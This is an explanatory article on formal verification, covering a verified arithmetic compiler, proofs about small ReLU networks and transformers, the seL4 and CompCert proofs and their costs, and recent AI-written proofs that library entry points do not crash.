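# Machine-checked proofs of software and proofs about trained neural networks

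## What does it mean to prove something about a program or a trained network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves on every possible input. Testing, the usual alternative, covers only the inputs someone tries. Engineers have verified a few substantial pieces of software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Nobody has a comparable proof for a trained neural network of practical size, although a network, like a program, is a finite object that turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules.

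*seL4*, an article on the proof of the seL4 kernel, illustrates the limits of testing with a fragment of C code that computes x/y when x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests (x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16) run every line and take every branch without error. The code still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, and when x = −1 and y = 0. A tester would find these two cases, but in a much larger program no tester can be sure of having found every such case.

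A proof about a program requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For anything longer than a few lines, it also requires a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A proof assistant is a program in which a person or an AI system builds a proof while a small trusted core checks every step.

### A compiler for arithmetic

A compiler translates programs from one language into another. Verifying a compiler for arithmetic is a standard first exercise in verification. The version here comes from Chlipala's *Library Cpdt.StackMachine*, a chapter of a textbook on Rocq. Blazy (2023) traces the idea to 1967 in *Verified compilation*, a set of lecture slides on CompCert.

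The source language has whole-number constants, addition and multiplication. The target is a machine with a stack, a pile of numbers that the machine can reach only from the top. One instruction pushes a number onto the stack. The others, add and multiply, remove the top two numbers and push the result. The compiler has two rules:

- A constant n becomes the single instruction "push n".
- An expression a + b becomes the code for b, then the code for a, then "add". Multiplication works the same way.

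So (2 + 2) × 7 becomes push 7, push 2, push 2, add, multiply. After each instruction in turn, the stack holds [7], [2, 7], [2, 2, 7], [4, 7] and [28], with the top written first.

Write value(e) for the ordinary value of an expression e, and run(c, s) for the stack that results from running code c on stack s. The specification is then one line, for every expression e:

    run(compile(e), []) = [value(e)]

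From an empty stack, in other words, the compiled code ends with exactly one number on the stack, and it is the right one.

There are infinitely many expressions, so the natural method is induction. One proves the claim for constants, then proves it for a + b, assuming it holds for a and for b. The constants are easy. In the second step, the code for b runs first, from an empty stack, and by assumption leaves [value(b)]. The code for a then starts with a nonempty stack, but the assumption about a covers only runs that start from an empty stack. It therefore does not apply, and the proof cannot continue. The theorem is true but too weak to use as its own induction assumption.

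The way out is to prove more. Chlipala's lemma covers any starting stack s and any further instructions p that come after the compiled code:

    run(compile(e) ++ p, s) = run(p, value(e) :: s)

Here ++ joins two lists of instructions and :: puts a number on top of a stack. For a constant n, both sides are the result of pushing n and carrying on with p. For a + b the argument takes three steps:

    run(compile(b) ++ compile(a) ++ [add] ++ p, s)
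      = run(compile(a) ++ [add] ++ p, value(b) :: s)      assumption for b
      = run([add] ++ p, value(a) :: value(b) :: s)        assumption for a
      = run(p, (value(a) + value(b)) :: s)                meaning of "add"

The second step, which failed before, now works because the assumption about a holds for every stack, including one that already has value(b) on it. The original theorem is the case where s and p are empty.

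*Module demo* (Leroy, 2013) keeps the failed first attempt in the file. It states the theorem, abandons the proof with an "Abort" command, proves a stronger lemma, and then derives the theorem as a corollary. Each trick in the compiler requires a fact that somebody has to supply in the proof. For example, the target machine has no subtract instruction, so the compiler turns a − b into code that negates b and adds, and the proof depends on the fact that a − b = a + (−b).

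The lemma rests on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If each step evaluates one sub-expression, the invariant is that the numbers already on the stack stay where they were. Invariants in real software take more work to prove. In a kernel, one might be that every backward link in a queue of waiting tasks points to the right element. *seL4* explains that checking the functions that handle the queue is not enough, because a stray write anywhere else in the kernel could break the invariant.

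Finding the lemma mostly means writing down what the compiler's author already knew. The author put the operands before the operator because they expected each piece of code to add one number to the stack and leave the rest of the stack alone, and without that expectation they would have had no reason to think the compiler worked. Once the lemma is stated, the rest is close to routine. Chlipala's final proof of the lemma has two commands, one that starts the induction and one that calls a general-purpose automated procedure.

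A bug in that procedure would not put the theorem at risk, because Rocq turns the commands into a complete proof object, which a relatively simple checker verifies from scratch. But the checker does not test whether the specification is the one its author meant. If someone had defined value(e) and the machine's "add" wrongly in the same way, the proof would still pass the check. Chlipala therefore evaluates a few sample expressions before proving anything. The theorem also concerns a machine with whole numbers of unlimited size and an unlimited stack, which no physical computer has.

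### What a trained network is

A neural network is a program consisting of a short set of instructions and a long table of numbers, called weights. People write the instructions, but the weights come from training, which starts with random values and adjusts them many times to reduce the network's errors on examples. Nobody chooses an individual weight, and usually nobody can say what it is for.

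The simplest ingredient of the recipe is the rectifier, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) takes a list of numbers x and computes

    W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

where the tables W₁ and W₂ and the lists b₁ and b₂ hold weights. Each number that goes through a ReLU belongs to one unit, or neuron, and together these units form a hidden layer.

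Some networks are small enough to design by hand. This one computes the larger of two numbers:

    f(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

The proof has two cases. If y ≤ x, then y − x is zero or negative, the ReLU gives 0, and the output is x. If y > x, the ReLU gives y − x, and the output is x + y − x = y. In both cases the output is max(x, y). (The bare x has to get past the hidden layer somehow, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x does the job. Hertrich and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, write out the resulting network, which has three ReLU units.)

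As with the compiler, the designer knew in advance that the theorem holds because the ReLU adds exactly the amount by which y exceeds x. Both theorems are also about idealised machines, whereas real computers store numbers with limited precision. For x = −10²⁰ and y = 1, standard floating-point arithmetic rounds y − x to 10²⁰, so the network outputs 0 instead of 1. A proof about the network as it runs would have to account for rounding.

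Every network built from ReLUs and weighted sums can be split into cases this way. Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) recall in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* that such a network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear formula (plus a constant) on each. In principle one could check the regions one at a time, but each ReLU is either on or off, so 100 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰.

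### Automatic and interactive provers

The user of an interactive prover supplies the idea of the proof, as Chlipala did when he gave Rocq the stronger lemma. An automatic prover receives only the program and the property, and searches for a proof without further help. The seL4 team, which used Isabelle interactively, says that interactive proof requires human creativity but is not limited to particular properties or to systems with a manageable number of states.

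The standard tools for neural networks are automatic, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes how the most common ones work. These tools take a range of inputs and bound the outputs. To avoid splitting into cases, they replace each ReLU with a simpler shape that contains it. For an input t between −1 and 1, the tightest such shape is a triangle, where the output is at least 0, at least t, and at most (t + 1)/2.

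The max network shows how loose the triangle method's bounds can be. Let x and y range from 0 to 1, so that the true output never exceeds 1. The triangle allows ReLU(y − x) to be as large as (y − x + 1)/2, which makes the output at most (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 that is 1.5. This upper bound is correct but 50% above the true maximum, even though a person can verify the network in two lines. Mao and colleagues cite a theorem that the triangle method cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, whatever its weights.

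Automatic tools can also split into cases, and on this example a single split at y = x restores the exact answer. Exact answers become harder to get as networks grow. Computing exactly how far one can perturb an input before a network's answer changes is coNP-hard, which in practice means that every known method takes exponential time on the worst networks. Tools therefore trade precision against time. An interactive prover avoids this tradeoff only when a person supplies an idea for the proof.

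A network can be found before anyone has an idea of how it works. Ruess and colleagues used a computer search to find networks with two hidden layers that compute the maximum of up to twelve numbers exactly, and a separate program checked the results in exact arithmetic. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) looks for a solution for six numbers that a person could follow. A search again found the formula, this time with the symmetry of a hexagon. If the six inputs are placed at the corners and each edge is given the larger of its two inputs, then twelve times the overall maximum equals twice the sum of the six edge values plus 39 further terms, each an absolute value with a plus or minus sign.

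Because rotating the hexagon changes nothing, the proof can assume that the largest input is at corner 0. The two edges at that corner then have the value M, and the other four have the values M − p₁ to M − p₄. Twice the sum of the edge values is therefore 12M − 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄). Myrisiotis shows by hand, without going through the 720 possible orderings of six numbers, that the 39 terms add up to exactly 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄).

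So a person can discover why a machine-found network works after it has been found, and turn the explanation into a short proof. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do the same with trained weights, but they are a harder case. The search was for exact solutions with a tidy structure, and every weight in the six-number network is a multiple of 1/6. Training is meant to reduce error, and the weights it produces satisfy such identities only approximately, if at all.

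### Transformers

Language models have a more elaborate recipe, the transformer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, study about the smallest version that still does something:

    h₀ = xE + P
    h₁ = h₀ + softmax(h₀ Q Kᵀ h₀ᵀ / √d) · h₀ V O
    logits = (last row of h₁) · U

The input x is a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. The embedding E turns each token into a vector (a list of d numbers), and P adds information about its position. The second line is attention, the step that moves information between positions. Each position gets a query (through Q) and a key (through K), and multiplying a query by a key gives a score. The softmax function converts a position's scores, excluding those for later positions, into positive fractions that add up to 1. The position then receives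 a mixture, in those proportions, of vectors computed from the other positions (through V and O). Finally, U produces the logits, one score for each possible output token, and the token with the highest score is the model's answer.

Full-size transformers have many attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer. The softmax in attention is a smooth function with no linear pieces, so a proof can't split attention into a finite number of linear cases as it can a ReLU network.

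### Undecidability and brute force

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of program behaviour for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove properties of a particular program, as they did for the compiler above. A tool may also answer "unknown" when it fails, and tools of this kind now settle many practical questions about whether programs halt. A 2011 column in Communications of the ACM discusses work by Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko on proving that programs terminate. Verification engineers have an easier task still, because they can choose which program to verify and can usually consult its author.

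Rice's theorem does not apply to a network with inputs of bounded length. The network always halts and has finitely many possible inputs, so running it on all of them would settle any question about its outputs. But there are too many inputs to try. Even the max network, which takes two 32-bit numbers, has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and checking a billion pairs per second would take nearly 600 years.

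Gross and colleagues trained their small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They checked all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, and chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which this was feasible. With ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A proof about such a model has to handle inputs in large groups, as the two-case argument does for max(x, y), and a person or a program has to work out what the groups are.

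## How were seL4 and CompCert proved correct?

A kernel has to handle any sequence of requests from the programs running on it, and a compiler has to handle any program it is given. The seL4 and CompCert teams mostly knew how to group these cases so that a proof could cover them, because they had designed the software themselves. Both teams developed the design and the proof together.

### Four descriptions of one kernel

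A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as they could, including the device drivers, into ordinary programs outside the kernel. The remaining 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code switch between running tasks, pass messages between them and control their access to memory. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) notes that the drawback of shrinking a kernel this far is that the remaining parts depend heavily on one another.

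The team worked with several descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last. The scheduler, which picks the next task (or thread) to run, shows how they differ:

- The abstract specification states what the kernel does. Here the scheduler picks any runnable thread, or else the idle thread, which does nothing.
- The executable specification states how. The scheduler goes through one queue per priority, from the highest down, and switches to the first runnable thread it finds.
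- The C code does the same with pointers, arrays and tightly packed data.
- The binary is the machine code that the processor runs. The team added this layer to the proof some years later.

The executable specification came from a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that forces programmers to make changes to shared data explicit. The kernel developers connected the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran real user programs on it, while a tool translated it into Isabelle for the proof team. The developers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need a runtime system much bigger than seL4. An error in the translation from Haskell would not invalidate the proofs, because the theorems are about the translated version and the C code, not the prototype.

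### Refinement

A program refines a specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the program. For example, where the abstract scheduler may pick any runnable thread, the executable one picks a particular runnable thread. The seL4 team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

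Behaviours can be arbitrarily long, so the proof goes one step at a time, using a method called forward simulation. Someone has to choose a relation R that states when a detailed state s matches an abstract state σ, and then prove the following for every kind of step:

    if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed system can go from s to s′,
    then the abstract system can go from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′)

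If the starting states match, then by induction the states match after any number of steps. The model represents user programs as steps that may change anything the user has access to, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

The scheduler's detailed step takes a thread from a queue and checks that it is runnable. This matches an abstract step only if the queue entry points to a thread and not to memory that now holds something else. The proof therefore needs another kernel-wide invariant, that every queue entry points to a thread.

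Refinement guarantees only what the specification requires. The abstract scheduler, taken by itself, would allow a kernel that always idles. This looseness also hindered the team's effort to prove that one program cannot obtain another's secrets, because an unrestricted scheduling choice could depend on a secret. Klein and colleagues report that removing such choices from the abstract specification and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months.

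*seL4*, the team's 2009 article, gives the size of each layer:

| Layer | Source code | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants | Lines of proof linking it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | about 75 | none |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 |

The seL4 proof was about 200,000 lines long, including libraries and generated proofs. In the refinement from abstract to executable specification, proving invariants took 80% of the effort, and showing that the steps of the two specifications correspond took the other 20%. The C layer needed no new invariants because the proofs about the layers above had already established them.

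### Reusing a block of memory

The hardest invariants concern deleting kernel objects so that the kernel can reuse their memory. If any reference to a deleted object remains, the kernel may later follow it and treat unrelated data as a thread, for example.

Programs on seL4 hold capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give access to one object. An "untyped" capability gives authority over a block of memory that its holder can turn into new objects. The kernel records in a tree which capabilities derive from which. To decide whether a block is safe to reuse, it checks whether the block's untyped capability has any children in the tree, which takes a single pointer comparison. The designers believed that this local check ruled out dangling references anywhere in the system. In simplified form, the proof needs four invariants to show that they were right:

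1. If an object contains references to other objects, some capability to it exists.
2. If one untyped capability covers part of another's block, it is a descendant of that other capability.
3. If a capability points to an object inside an untyped capability's block, it is a descendant of that untyped capability.
4. If object x refers to object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x.

Suppose the untyped capability has no children. By invariant 3, no capability points to any object in the block, and by invariant 1 those objects then contain no references. If something elsewhere still referred to one of them, invariant 4 would require that object to hold a reference back, and it holds none. So nothing refers to the block, and the kernel can reuse it. (Invariant 2 does the same job for smaller untyped blocks inside the large one.)

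As with the arithmetic compiler, this proof follows the designers' own argument and fills in the gaps. The laborious part was showing that every operation in the kernel preserves all four statements and the other invariants, more than 150 in all.

### How the proof and the design changed each other

Parts of seL4 were designed to make the proof easier. Most system calls have a checking phase, which changes nothing, followed by an execution phase, which cannot fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a half-finished operation, and nobody has to prove that it does so correctly. The kernel also runs with interrupts switched off and checks for them only at a few chosen points, so no interrupt handler can run while an invariant is temporarily broken. This makes the kernel slower to respond to interrupts. The team's conservative estimate of the longest delay was about half a millisecond, whereas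 makers of commercial real-time systems typically claim a few microseconds.

The programmers also gave up some features of C. For instance, they could not take the address of a local variable, because the proof tools assumed that nothing else could access it. But the proof also helped them simplify code. In one case, an invariant from the proof showed that most of a planned optimisation was unnecessary, so they cut a patch of about 20 lines to one.

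seL4's first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and roughly half of them fixed bugs. Apart from a surprising number of typos, these bugs were mostly mistakes in the developers' reasoning, such as leaving out checks on user input, overlooking a side effect that broke an invariant halfway through an operation, or assuming that something was true at a point where it wasn't.

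By the time the C proof began, testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found 144 more. None were flaws in the algorithms, because the earlier refinement had already dealt with those. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that someone had forgotten to update. One piece of code compared an interrupt number with NULL, although the hardware signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF. Many of these small mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

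The seL4 team had written and optimised a fast path for messages before verifying it, and the code had a few errors in rare cases. Fixing them increased the time per message from 224 to 259 processor cycles, and later optimisation reduced it to 227. The developers were experts who had thought hard about correctness, but some of their reasoning was still wrong, so a designer's explanation, though a good outline for a proof, has to be checked.

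### What the effort figures count

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different things. Klein and colleagues put design and coding at 2.2 person-years, of which the C code took only two months. They put the proof at 20.5 person-years:

- 9 for general tools, libraries and a formal definition of C
- about 0.5 for the two specifications
- 11 for the proofs about seL4 itself (8 for the first refinement and 3 for the second)

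Together with the design and code, this makes 22.7 person-years. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about 25 because it includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. It also gives about 12 for the kernel verification itself, presumably the 11 plus the specifications. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the same total of 25 for design, documentation, code and proof.

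So the proof took five times as much work as developing the kernel, or about nine times with the tools included. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would need 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development. A standard model for estimating effort predicts 4 person-years for developing such a kernel with no proof at all. These figures date from when people wrote proofs by hand, before AI systems could do it.

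### CompCert and semantic preservation

A proof about C code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler introduces a bug. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler that translates a large subset of C into assembly code for the processors used in aircraft and other critical systems.

The theorem is about observable behaviour, meaning whether a program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" (by reading outside an array, for example), together with the input and output it performs along the way. One might ask that the source program and the compiled program have exactly the same behaviours. This is too strict. C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, and the compiled program then runs normally where the source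 would have gone wrong. CompCert's specification is therefore:

    if the compiler produces code C from source S, and S cannot go wrong,
    then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S

For correct source programs, this is refinement again. The first condition also matters because a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. Ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people care about.

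Leroy proves the statement in a slightly different direction, by showing that the compiled program can do whatever the source does. This is enough because the languages in the proof are deterministic. Each program has exactly one behaviour in a given environment, so a compiled program that can behave like the source always does.

In the 2009 version, the verified part has 14 passes and eight intermediate languages between the C subset (Clight) and the assembly code:

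    Clight → C#minor → Cminor → CminorSel → RTL → LTL → LTLin → Linear → Mach → assembly

Each pass has its own preservation theorem, and the theorems chain together as seL4's two refinements do. Many neighbouring languages are nearly identical because Leroy found it easier to define a new language for each small variation than to reason about subsets of a few large ones. The compilation methods are textbook technology from the early 1990s. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than those from GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimisation level.

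### A simulation proof for register allocation

Programs use as many variables as they like, but a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage. The register allocation pass assigns each variable x a location φ(x), which is either a register or a place in slower memory. Variables have to share registers, and the pass has to work out which ones can. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, a set of lecture slides, uses a loop that adds up the numbers in a table:

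    before                     after
    a = i << 2                 r4 = r3 << 2
    b = load(tbl, a)           r4 = load(r1, r4)
    c = float(b)               f2 = float(r4)
    s = s + c                  f1 = f1 + f2
    i = i + 1                  r3 = r3 + 1

The variable a holds a position in the table (i times 4), and b holds the number stored there. Once the program has loaded b, it never reads this value of a again, so both variables can use register r4.

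The pass first finds which variables are live at each point, meaning the program may still read their current values. It then builds an interference graph, with an edge between any two variables that must not share a location. Finally, it "colours" the graph by assigning each variable a location so that no two connected variables get the same one.

The proof is a simulation, so it needs a relation between the two programs' states. Write E(x) for the value of variable x in the original program and R(l) for the contents of location l in the compiled one. The obvious choice is to require E(x) = R(φ(x)) for every variable. But this fails as soon as the loop has loaded b, because r4 then holds b and no longer holds a. The relation that works, which Leroy calls agreement at program point p, is:

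    E(x) = R(φ(x)) for every variable x that is live at p

The simulation diagram, with M for the contents of memory, is then:

    original program                          compiled program

    (p, E, M)      ──── agree at p ────       (p, R, M)
        │                                         ┊
     one step                                  one step
        ↓                                         ↓
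    (p′, E′, M′)   ┄┄┄┄ agree at p′ ┄┄┄┄      (p′, R′, M′)

The solid lines are given, and the dotted lines must be proved. If the instruction is x = y + z and the program uses its result later, then y and z are both live before it. By agreement, the compiled program therefore adds the same two numbers and puts the right sum in φ(x). Any other variable w that is live afterwards was also live before, so its location already held the right value. The instruction doesn't overwrite that value, because an edge connects w and x in the graph, which means φ(w) and φ(x) are different locations.

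Each rule in the allocator's design appears in this argument as a lemma:

| What the designer relies on | What the lemma states | What it gives the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A value matters only if the program may still read it | The computed sets of live variables include every variable they should | y, z and w hold the right values before the step |
| Values needed at the same time can't share a location | The graph has an edge between x and each other variable live after the assignment | w and x are connected |
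| Colouring separates connected variables | If w and x are connected, φ(w) ≠ φ(x) | Writing x leaves w intact |

(Instructions that only copy one variable to another need a special case.) Leroy remarks that the standard rules for liveness and interference are exactly the minimal conditions that keep the relation true. The proof also needs a definition of liveness in terms of program behaviour, which compiler writers can do without because they compute liveness with a procedure. The slides define the opposite property, calling x dead at p if the program behaves the same whatever value x has there.

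Leroy found that many simple translations, which the compiler literature often treats as obvious, were surprisingly hard to prove correct. By 2009, CompCert had taken about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Of those lines, 14% were the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages, and 76% were proof. By 2011, after the team had extended the C subset and added more types of processor, the totals were 4 person-years and 50,000 lines.

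### Untrusted code with a proved checker

Finding a good colouring is hard in general, so compilers use heuristics. CompCert's heuristic is complicated enough that Leroy chose not to prove it correct. Instead, a small checker written in Rocq examines its output. The checker stops the compilation if the two ends of any edge in the graph have the same location. It also checks that no variable has a location of the wrong kind, such as an integer in a floating-point register. Leroy calls the correctness proof for the edge check "trivial".

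A bug in the colouring code can then make compilation fail but can't lead to wrong machine code. The same holds for any unverified step whose output goes through a proved checker. The checker needs a short list of conditions that are enough for correctness and easier to test than to achieve.

The conditions don't have to reflect how the untrusted code works. Another of Leroy's examples is software pipelining, an optimisation that starts the next round of a loop before the current one has finished. Its designers reason about which instructions depend on which. The checker ignores all of that. It takes the original loop body B and the three pieces that the optimiser produces, an opening P, a repeated middle S and an ending E, and tests two main conditions, where j and k are numbers the optimiser supplies and ≈ means "has the same effect as":

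    P; E ≈ B^j            the opening and ending do the work of j rounds
    S; E ≈ E; B^k         one more middle piece does the work of k more rounds

The second condition lets one move E to the left past each S in turn, so for any number n of repetitions:

    P; S^n; E  ≈  P; E; B^(kn)  ≈  B^(j+kn)

The checker tests each condition by running both sides on symbols instead of numbers and comparing the resulting formulas. This optimisation can therefore be proved correct without using its designer's reasons, but only because someone found two conditions that a program can test on short pieces of code and that guarantee correctness for loops of any length.

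The seL4 team applied this approach to a whole compiler. Their original theorem covered the C code and assumed that GCC compiled it correctly. Later, as Klein and colleagues describe, they built a tool that translates each function's machine code into logic and uses automatic solvers to prove that it refines the C version. At GCC's first optimisation level, the tool succeeded for every function in the original proof except those containing special hardware instructions. At the second level, it succeeded for 214 of 266. The work took about 2 person-years. Unlike CompCert's checker, the tool has not itself been proved correct, so users have to trust it.

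### What the theorems assume

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be right for the theorem to hold of the real system. With the binary proof in place, seL4's includes the hand-written assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, the formal model of the processor's instructions, the hardware itself, and the proof tools. Leroy lists four items for CompCert:

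- the formal definitions of C and of the assembly language
- the unverified parts at either end (the parser, the assembler and the linker)
- the tools that turn the Rocq code into a program one can run
- Rocq itself, which Leroy considers the least worrying of the four

The definitions are perhaps the most delicate, because nobody can prove that a formal definition of C matches the written standard and programmers' understanding of the language. The same goes for seL4's abstract specification. Proving further properties of the specification helps, and the refinement theorem makes this much less work. The proof that programs on seL4 can't change data without permission took about 7 person-months, which the team estimates is a tenth of the effort a direct proof about the C code would have taken.

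Two verified systems do not automatically work together. When the seL4 team first compiled their kernel with CompCert, the kernel crashed because a linker script assumed things that were true of GCC but that the C standard does not guarantee. The team fixed this easily, but a deeper mismatch remained. Kernel code deliberately breaks some rules of the C standard, for example by turning integers into pointers, and as the team understood it, CompCert's theorem does not cover programs that do this.

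Experience since then suggests that the remaining errors are in the trusted base. By the seL4 project's own count, published on its website, the verified code has had no functional correctness defects since the proof was completed in 2009. That count covers more than 15 years of use and testing, with hundreds of tests on every code change. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

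In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) independently tested CompCert and other C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, apparently including earlier versions of CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But in a passage that Leroy quotes, they say that the early 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying. They had found bugs in the middle end, the part that transforms and optimises code, of every other compiler, but found none in CompCert's.

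These tests complement the proof because they ran the whole finished compiler. They therefore also exercised parts of the trusted base that the theorem assumes are correct, including the parser and the tools used to build the compiler.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Software changes, and each change can break a proof. The seL4 team rechecks its proofs automatically after every change, which shows which parts need repair. Klein and colleagues report what some of the repairs cost:

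| Change to seL4 | Effort to verify it |
|---|---|
| A small local optimisation (about a day's coding) | 2 to 3 days |
| A new system call that combines existing ones (a day's work) | less than a week |
| A new way of managing the scheduler's queues | 9 person-months |
| Single-use "reply" capabilities (under 5% of the code) | about 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces (12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added) | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

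The work a change requires depends less on the amount of code than on how many invariants the change affects. seL4's old scheduler left blocked threads in its queues and removed them later, which occasionally took a long time. The new one keeps only runnable threads in the queues. This rule is easy to state, but it is a new invariant for the whole kernel, and almost every interaction with the scheduler had to change.

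Reply capabilities caused more trouble because the kernel creates them on the fly and deletes them after one use, whereas the existing proof relied on careful restrictions on when capabilities could appear and disappear. Some of the conditions the new code needed turned out to be false, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change old invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

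Some improvements never reach the verified version. In 2014 the seL4 team had an unverified fast path that took 188 cycles per message, compared with 227 for the verified one. They saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster one, but thought the work would bring diminishing returns.

The proofs have also grown as the team added theorems and supported new hardware. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports over 600,000 lines of proof for a kernel that still had about 10,000 lines of C. It also reports that the length of a proof in seL4 rose roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proved, measured by the number of definitions involved.

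CompCert has kept changing too. Its news page lists a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and version 3.17 in February 2026. In March 2026, the compiler qualified for use on a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and for the first time a maker of critical avionics software could count the use of a verified compiler towards certification. Proved checkers make some of this upkeep easier, because the developers can change an untrusted heuristic without changing the checker's proof. By 2010 Blazy and two colleagues had proved a colouring heuristic correct directly, but the new register allocator that CompCert adopted in 2013 relies on checking the result afterwards.

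## Is the cost of writing proofs still the obstacle?

The effort of writing proofs was a large obstacle until recently. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for a kernel of under 10,000 lines of C, and few projects could spare that much labor. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor gives two other reasons why verified software is rare. Older programming languages may have no mathematical definition to reason from, and people may not adopt verified code once it exists.

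In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would make proofs cheaper to write. A language model may write an invalid proof, but the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Within a year, AI systems had written several checked proofs many times longer than seL4's.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

One of these projects applied verification to ordinary software that was not designed to be verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this joint work with Theorem, a verification company whose earlier report, *lf-lean*, argued that AI was improving at verification faster than expected. Two of its authors, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, also wrote the compact-proofs paper about small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

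The starting point was fuzzing, a kind of testing in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, does this for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and hands it to the library. The entry point already contains a specification of sorts, because whatever the bytes are, the library should not crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned this expectation into a theorem:

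    for every input x under 64 MB,
    the compiled program run on x exits normally
    (no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion)

There are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's trusted core checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

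The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. This means that neither the compiler nor the formal definition of C that Leroy worried about has to be trusted, but it makes the proofs very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or some 33 lines per instruction. That binary's proof is about three times as long as the original seL4 proof.

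The property is weak, since a library that returned the wrong answer to every request without crashing would satisfy it. But attackers often use memory errors to take over machines, and much of the code did not satisfy even this property. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Proof attempts tend to find such bugs because they get stuck at any instruction that could go wrong. The prover then has to find either the missing invariant or an input that triggers the failure.

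For a patched library, the theorem applies to the patched version, not to the copies already in use. Some proof attempts also failed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets it could not prove, and proofs for those that needed no code changes.

Anthropic and Theorem also tried stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python implementation, behaves. No proof could show that the description was right, so the researchers compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed on 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were edge cases the researchers already knew about.

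### From a simple machine to the ones people use

The no-crash theorems assume a simple machine that runs one program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. They also assume that all the library code is built into the program file. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual C library on Linux, as a separate shared file.

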